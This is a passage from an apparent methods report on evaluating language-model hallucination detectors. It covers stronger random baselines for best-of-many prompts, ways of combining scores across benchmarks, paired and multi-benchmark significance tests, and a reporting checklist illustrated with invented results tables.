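Chance is also higher than it looks when researchers try several prompts, layers or settings and report the best. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t attempts with the best of t random guessers. Let B(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of N items right. The probability that all t guessers get at most k right is B(k)ᵗ, so the expected accuracy of the best one is

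(1/N) × Σ k × [B(k)ᵗ − B(k − 1)ᵗ]

where the sum runs over k from 0 to N. Yauney and Mimno call this the maximum random baseline. For ten prompts that do no better than a coin toss on 100 items, half of them errors, it comes to 57.7 percent (they give 57.5):

| | One no-skill prompt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 50% | 57.7% |
| Probability of at least 60 right | 2.8% | 25% |
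| Number right needed for a p-value below 0.05 | 59 | 64 |

An accuracy of 60 percent would be fairly good evidence of skill for a single prompt but almost none for the best of ten. With 1,000 items, the baseline for the best of ten falls to 52.4 percent. The same reasoning applies to AUROC. The best of ten independent no-skill detectors scores on average about 1.54 standard errors above 0.5, which is 0.59 with 50 errors and 50 correct answers.

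Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six small language models on 16 multiple-choice tasks, with up to 200 prompts for each combination. The best prompt beat the usual baseline in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255 (22 percent), it didn't beat the maximum random baseline.

They also tested whether the stricter baseline predicts success on new data. They chose the best prompt on three quarters of each dataset and checked whether it beat chance on the remaining quarter. It did so 73 percent of the time. The usual baseline correctly predicted whether the prompt would beat chance in 82 percent of cases, and the stricter one in 79 percent. However, many prompts that passed the usual baseline then failed, while those that passed the stricter one were more likely to succeed. As a detector of success, the usual baseline has an AUROC of 0.67 and the stricter one 0.80.

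The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten wordings of a judge's prompt usually produce similar verdicts, so their best score is less likely to be high by chance, and the baseline is somewhat too high. A permutation test avoids this assumption. The researcher shuffles the labels, scores all ten prompts against them, records the highest score, and repeats this many times. The best score on the real labels is evidence that the detector works only if it exceeds nearly all of the recorded scores.

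HalluScan shows how much the number of combinations tested can matter. Its highest AUROC among 54 combinations of method, model and domain is 0.915. That value comes from 50 answers to science questions, a domain where the models averaged only three or four correct answers each. With four correct answers and 46 wrong ones, the AUROC of a detector with no skill has a standard error of about 0.15, so one very high value among 54 is unsurprising.

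A reader can apply these corrections only by knowing how many attempts there were. Yauney and Mimno examined a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 on prompting with examples. Three stated that they reported the best result over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times it had used the evaluation data.

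## How should results on several benchmarks be combined and reported?

Researchers who test detectors on several benchmarks usually want to say which detector is best overall, but the ranking can depend on how they combine the scores. The next table shows invented balanced accuracies for three detectors. Half the answers on each benchmark are wrong, and the trivial baseline uses only answer length.

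| Benchmark | Answers | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Trivial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 8,000 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Trivia questions | 500 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Medical questions | 500 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Customer support | 500 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Five ways of combining these scores produce three different winners:

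| Way of combining | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all answers | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 | A |
| Mean of the five scores | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.69 | B |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | C |
| Worst score | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | A |
| Benchmarks on which it beats the trivial baseline | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | C |

Pooling treats the 10,000 answers as one benchmark. Summaries make up 80 percent of them, so A ranks first because it is good at detecting errors in summaries. That ranking is right for an operator whose own answers are 80 percent summaries, but the size of a benchmark often reflects only how much labeling its designers could afford. If error rates differed between the benchmarks, pooling would also reward a detector for recognizing which benchmark an answer came from.

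The mean weights every benchmark equally and treats a point on one as equal to a point on any other. B has the highest mean because of the trivia questions. Its mean over the other four benchmarks is the lowest of the three.

Average rank ignores the size of a lead, so C's 2-point leads over B in mathematics and medicine outweigh B's 26-point lead in trivia. If B had led on those two benchmarks, its average rank would be 1.6 and C's 2.2. Ranks also depend on which other detectors are in the comparison. A fourth detector that scored 0.60, 0.80, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.57 would finish last by both mean score and average rank, but including it would move B (average rank 2.0) ahead of C (2.2).

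A detector's worst score suits an operator who can't predict what the detector will have to check. But small benchmarks produce extreme scores by luck, so the worst score tends to fall as more of them are added. Counting the benchmarks on which a detector beats a baseline shows whether it meets a minimum standard everywhere, but not by how much. Detector C, for example, beats the baseline on customer support by only one point.

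Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, considers averages meaningless when scores on different datasets aren't comparable, and warns that one extreme result can dominate them. He makes an exception for sets of related problems. OpenHalDet shows both difficulties. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, Li and colleagues report a higher overall average AUROC for SAPLMA (0.757) than for MIND (0.742). That average weights all 17 datasets equally, so question answering, with eight datasets, gets nearly half the weight. If the eight scenarios are weighted equally instead, MIND leads by 0.747 to 0.731.

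Even SAPLMA's lead in the first average comes from one dataset, HotpotQA, where it scored 0.953 and MIND scored 0.578. Without HotpotQA, MIND leads in that average too. The detectors' HotpotQA scores for this generator are all multiples of 1/64 or 1/128, which suggests that the test set allowed only 64 pairings of a wrong answer with a correct one, for example from eight wrong and eight correct answers.

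### Comparing two detectors on the same answers

Suppose detectors X and Y judge the same 1,000 answers, and X classifies 850 correctly and Y 830. X alone is right on 45 answers and Y alone on 25. They agree on the other 930, so those don't help to show which is better. The p-value from McNemar's test is the probability that a fair coin would split 70 answers at least as unevenly as 45 to 25, which is about 0.02. The 95 percent confidence interval for X's lead is 2 percentage points, give or take 1.6. If each detector had scored the same on a different set of 1,000 answers, the margin would be 3.2 points instead of 1.6.

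Researchers apply the test to only the wrong answers to compare recall, and to only the correct answers to compare false alarm rates. For AUROC or F1, they can use a paired bootstrap. They draw 1,000 answers at random with replacement, score both detectors on the same draw, and record the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the confidence interval.

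C's 2-point lead over B on medical questions is ten answers out of 500. If the two detectors disagreed on 100 answers, C would be right on 55 of them and B on 45, which gives a p-value of 0.37. Readers can check such leads only if the researchers publish each detector's output for every answer. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017), Dror, Baumer and colleagues reanalyzed four published comparisons and had to get the p-values for two of them from the original researchers.

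These methods assume that the answers are independent. RAGTruth contains six responses to each of 2,965 prompts, and a prompt that confuses a detector once is likely to confuse it again. If there are m answers per prompt, and r is the correlation between a detector's successes on two answers to the same prompt, the variance of its accuracy is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With six answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the factor is 2.5. RAGTruth's 17,790 responses would then give as much information as about 7,100 independent ones, and the interval would be 1.6 times as wide as if all the responses were independent. Drawing prompts instead of responses in the bootstrap, and including all the responses to each prompt drawn, corrects for this. Claims taken from the same answer should be kept together in the same way.

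Intervals also show how little evidence some benchmarks provide. For SAPLMA on Llama-3.2-3B's answers, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA (interval 0.81 to 0.84, from 1,964 answers) and 0.78 on the programming test HumanEval (interval 0.56 to 0.94, from 33 answers). The overall average still gives both scores the same weight.

### Tests over several benchmarks

A paired test on one benchmark shows whether one detector is better than another on that benchmark. To test whether it is better in general, Demšar treats each benchmark as one observation, so five benchmarks give a sample size of five, however many answers they contain.

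For comparing two detectors, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test. The researcher takes the difference in score on each benchmark, ranks the differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the benchmarks each detector won. In the invented table, B beat C by 0.26 and 0.02, and C beat B by 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. The three smallest differences are tied for ranks 1 to 3, so each gets the average rank of 2. B's total is 5 + 2 = 7 and C's is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. These totals are too close to be evidence of a difference between the detectors.

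The simpler sign test counts only wins. In Demšar's example, tuning a program that builds decision trees improved its AUROC on 11 of 14 datasets, with ties split between the two versions. The signed-rank test gives rank totals of 93 and 12 and a p-value of about 0.01. The sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057, although Demšar's table of critical values lists 11 wins out of 14 as significant at the 5 percent level. The table's values are right for a one-sided test. In a two-sided test, even five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.0625 with either method, so five benchmarks can never reach significance at the usual 0.05 level.

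With more than two detectors, Demšar uses the Friedman test to find out whether the average ranks differ by more than luck. If they do, two detectors differ significantly when their average ranks are at least

q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

apart, where k is the number of detectors, N is the number of benchmarks, and q comes from a table. For three detectors on five benchmarks, this distance is 1.48. The average ranks of A, B and C span only 0.4. García and Herrera (2008) propose more powerful tests for comparing every pair.

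Many papers instead test each benchmark separately and count the significant wins. Demšar objects that this ignores evidence. If one method beat another on each of 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly, the count would be zero even though chance could not plausibly explain the result. Dror and colleagues object that the count can also be too high. With five benchmarks and no real difference, the chance of at least one "significant" win is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. With 100 benchmarks, it is 99.4 percent.

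Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure for identifying the benchmarks on which X is really better. It compares the smallest of N p-values with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the p-values on five benchmarks are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20, four are below 0.05, but only the first two are significant under Holm's procedure, because 0.03 exceeds 0.05/3.

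If a researcher only wants to know how many benchmarks X wins, combining the p-values can give a higher number than testing each benchmark separately. To claim at least u wins, the researcher sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and tests whether the rest are jointly too small to be due to chance. In a comparison of two programs for analyzing sentences on seven kinds of text, only two differences were significant when tested separately, but the combined p-values supported a claim of at least five.

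Fisher's method of combining p-values requires independent benchmarks. Dror and colleagues count datasets as independent if they share no samples and neither is a transformation of the other. In a simulation with no real differences, where two thirds of the datasets were correlated, Fisher's method produced at least one false win 23 percent of the time, compared with the intended 5 percent. A more conservative method that allows for any kind of dependence did so 4.6 percent of the time.

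Benchmarks of model errors are often not independent. OpenHalDet, for example, includes both HotpotQA and HaluEval, which share questions. If three of five benchmarks use the same questions, five wins are closer to three independent wins, and three wins out of three have a two-sided p-value of only 0.25. Transfer experiments can have the same problem. TriLens reports 12 transfer tests, but they use only four test sets, three times each. Benchmarks can also be related through their labels. If one language model labeled all of them, a detector that shares its blind spots will have an advantage on every benchmark. A simple precaution is to average related benchmarks first and count each group once.

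### What to report

No way of combining scores suits every reader, so a report should contain enough for readers to make their own comparison. For each benchmark, they need:

- the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives at a threshold fixed before the test, from which they can calculate every other score at that threshold
- the base rate
- AUROC with an interval, calculated by resampling sources if several answers share one
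- precision at a few stated base rates, including the one expected in use
- the scores of a constant baseline and a trivial one
- separate results for each task
- who or what made the labels, how often labelers agreed, and whether they saw the detector's output
- how many answers were refusals, how the scores treat them, and how many the detector flagged
- all the data used for tuning, including the choice of threshold, prompt, layer and score direction, with the number of settings tried
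- the generator's name and version, and the date of its answers
- the cost, including any extra answers the generator has to produce

### A completed report

The next table shows such a report for an invented detector that compares answers with a source document. Each benchmark has 1,000 scored answers, each with a different source. The September 2026 version of an invented model generated the answers in October 2026.

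| | Summaries | Document questions | Support chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used for tuning | 600 other summaries from this benchmark; one setting tried | none | none |
| Labels | two people, kappa 0.80; detector's output hidden | two people, kappa 0.74; detector's output hidden | language model; people agreed with 194 of 200 labels |
| Refusals, left out of the scores | 40, of which 3 flagged | 85, of which 10 flagged | 160, of which 120 flagged |
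| Base rate | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| True positives, false positives | 240, 70 | 130, 120 | 30, 380 |
| False negatives, true negatives | 60, 630 | 70, 680 | 20, 570 |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) | 0.64 (0.56–0.72) |
| AUROC of length and task type alone | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| AUROC by task | news 0.93, meetings 0.92 | medical 0.80, general 0.78 | one task |
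| Precision at base rates of 5% and 20% | 30%, 67% | 19%, 52% | 7%, 27% |
| Time per 1,000 answers | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Extra answers from the generator | none | none | none |

The version and date let readers see when the results are no longer current because the generator has changed. The tuning line shows that the threshold was set on the same benchmark as the first column's results, so that column does not test transfer. The other two columns are strict transfer tests.

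The counts all come from one threshold, so the threshold was not chosen to suit each benchmark. At that threshold, the false alarm rate rises from 10 percent on summaries to 40 percent on support chats. The accuracy of 0.81 on document questions is not evidence of skill when compared with the accuracy of never flagging. Better evidence comes from the AUROC, whose interval excludes 0.5 on all three benchmarks, so luck is unlikely to explain any of the three results.

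Length and task type can't explain the result on summaries. They explain more of the result on document questions, because 35 percent of the medical answers are wrong but only 5 percent of the general ones. The scores by task show that the detector does more than distinguish medical questions from general ones, but someone who uses it on only one kind should expect about 0.79, not 0.84. On support chats, the detector scores barely higher than the trivial baseline, so it may have learned nothing beyond length.

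Labeling mistakes are another possible explanation. People disagreed with 3 percent of the language model's labels, which suggests about 30 mistakes among the 1,000. If all 30 were among the 50 answers labeled as errors and were unrelated to the detector's scores, an observed AUROC of 0.64 would correspond to a true one of 0.85. This is the extreme case, but people could find out how many of those 50 labels are wrong by checking the answers.

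Without the line on refusals, a reader could think an operator would see only 410 flags on the chats. The detector also flagged 120 refusals, so the operator would see 530 flags for 30 errors found. The precision line keeps readers from overestimating how many flags on summaries would be right. On the benchmark, 77 percent are right, but at a base rate of 5 percent only 30 percent would be, even if recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same. The compute lines show that the generator does no unreported work, which matters in a comparison with methods that need several extra answers to each question.

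### Published guidance

Dubanowska and colleagues want researchers to start with a rigorous definition of a hallucination, and suggest working on narrow, clearly defined kinds, such as claims about entities the model doesn't know. Besides the baselines and tests on new data described earlier, they recommend checking that a detector obeys logic, for example by responding correctly when someone negates a statement or rewrites "not both A and B" as "not A or not B." At the very least, they say, researchers should report RAGTruth results by task. Their advice mainly concerns whether a detector has learned the right thing, and doesn't cover how many of its flags would be correct in use.

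OpenHalDet runs all detectors on the same material through a standard pipeline, so differences in preparation can't be mistaken for differences in skill. Some choices still need to be reported, such as how the direction of each score is chosen. According to the description of the bootstrap, OpenHalDet's main evaluation fixes this direction using the full test set, which explains why no published AUROC is below 0.5.

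OpenHalDet also reports running times. For up to 100 answers, perplexity took 4.5 seconds and semantic entropy took 444, most of it spent generating five extra answers per question. The entropy measure SAR uses the same extra answers but is listed at only 5.1 seconds, which apparently excludes the time to generate them. Running times are therefore hard to compare unless the report states what they include.

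Medicine has had a reporting standard for diagnostic tests since 2003. The first version of STARD had 25 items and a diagram showing how many patients remained at each stage and why others were excluded, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*. The current version, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, has 30. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* picks out six that are specific to test accuracy, and all of them have counterparts for error detectors:

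| STARD item | Counterpart for an error detector |
|---|---|
| Intended use and clinical role | whose answers it will check, and what happens to flagged ones |
| Reference standard and how it was applied | who or what made the labels, and from what evidence |
| Cut-offs | the threshold and the data used to set it |
| Whether test readers were masked | whether an LLM judge or its operators could see the labels |
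| Handling of missing data | refusals, unlabeled answers and failed detector runs |
| Accuracy with confidence intervals | recall, false alarm rate and AUROC with intervals |

Researchers can easily overlook an error detector's intended use, because a benchmark, unlike a study of a medical test, has no patients or clinic. But without an intended use, nobody can choose the base rates for the precision line or decide whether a miss is worse than a false alarm.

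A checklist doesn't guarantee complete reports. Reporting improved in the years after STARD appeared, but *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of only 19.7 of the 30 checklist items. Only five mentioned following STARD. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* calls for help from journal editors, reviewers and funders as well as researchers.

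### The dispute over a single headline number

Researchers disagree about whether to give a headline score. One number is easier to use than a long report, and people choosing a detector will make up their own summary if researchers don't supply one. Naming the score in advance also limits selective reporting, because six scores on five benchmarks make 30 numbers, and a mediocre detector will probably look good on some of them. Li and colleagues use AUROC as their main score and average it over all datasets. Dror and colleagues want researchers to use many more datasets, and argue that a few easily interpreted numbers make this manageable. They prefer to count the datasets on which one method is reliably better, which avoids averaging unlike scores.

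Belikova and Rykov argue against combining results across benchmarks. They say that a score describes a detector together with a benchmark, so headline scores from different settings aren't comparable even when they have the same name. When a benchmark requires a detector to find an error, locate it and name its type, a single score can hide which of these tasks the detector does badly. They want every score reported with the source of supervision, the calibration method and the rule for combining verdicts.

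Researchers can reasonably use a headline number to rank detectors on a fixed set of benchmarks if they choose it before seeing the results and also publish the separate scores. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular operator should use a detector. The total harm from mistakes is more useful for that decision, and the operator can calculate it from the four counts. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10. On the 1,000 summaries in the completed report, never flagging causes 300 × 10 = 3,000 units of harm, and using the detector causes 60 × 10 + 70 = 670. On the support chats, never flagging causes 500 units and using the detector causes 20 × 10 + 380 = 580, so the operator would be better off without it. If a miss did 20 units of harm, the detector would be worth using on the chats too, because it would reduce the total from 1,000 units to 780.
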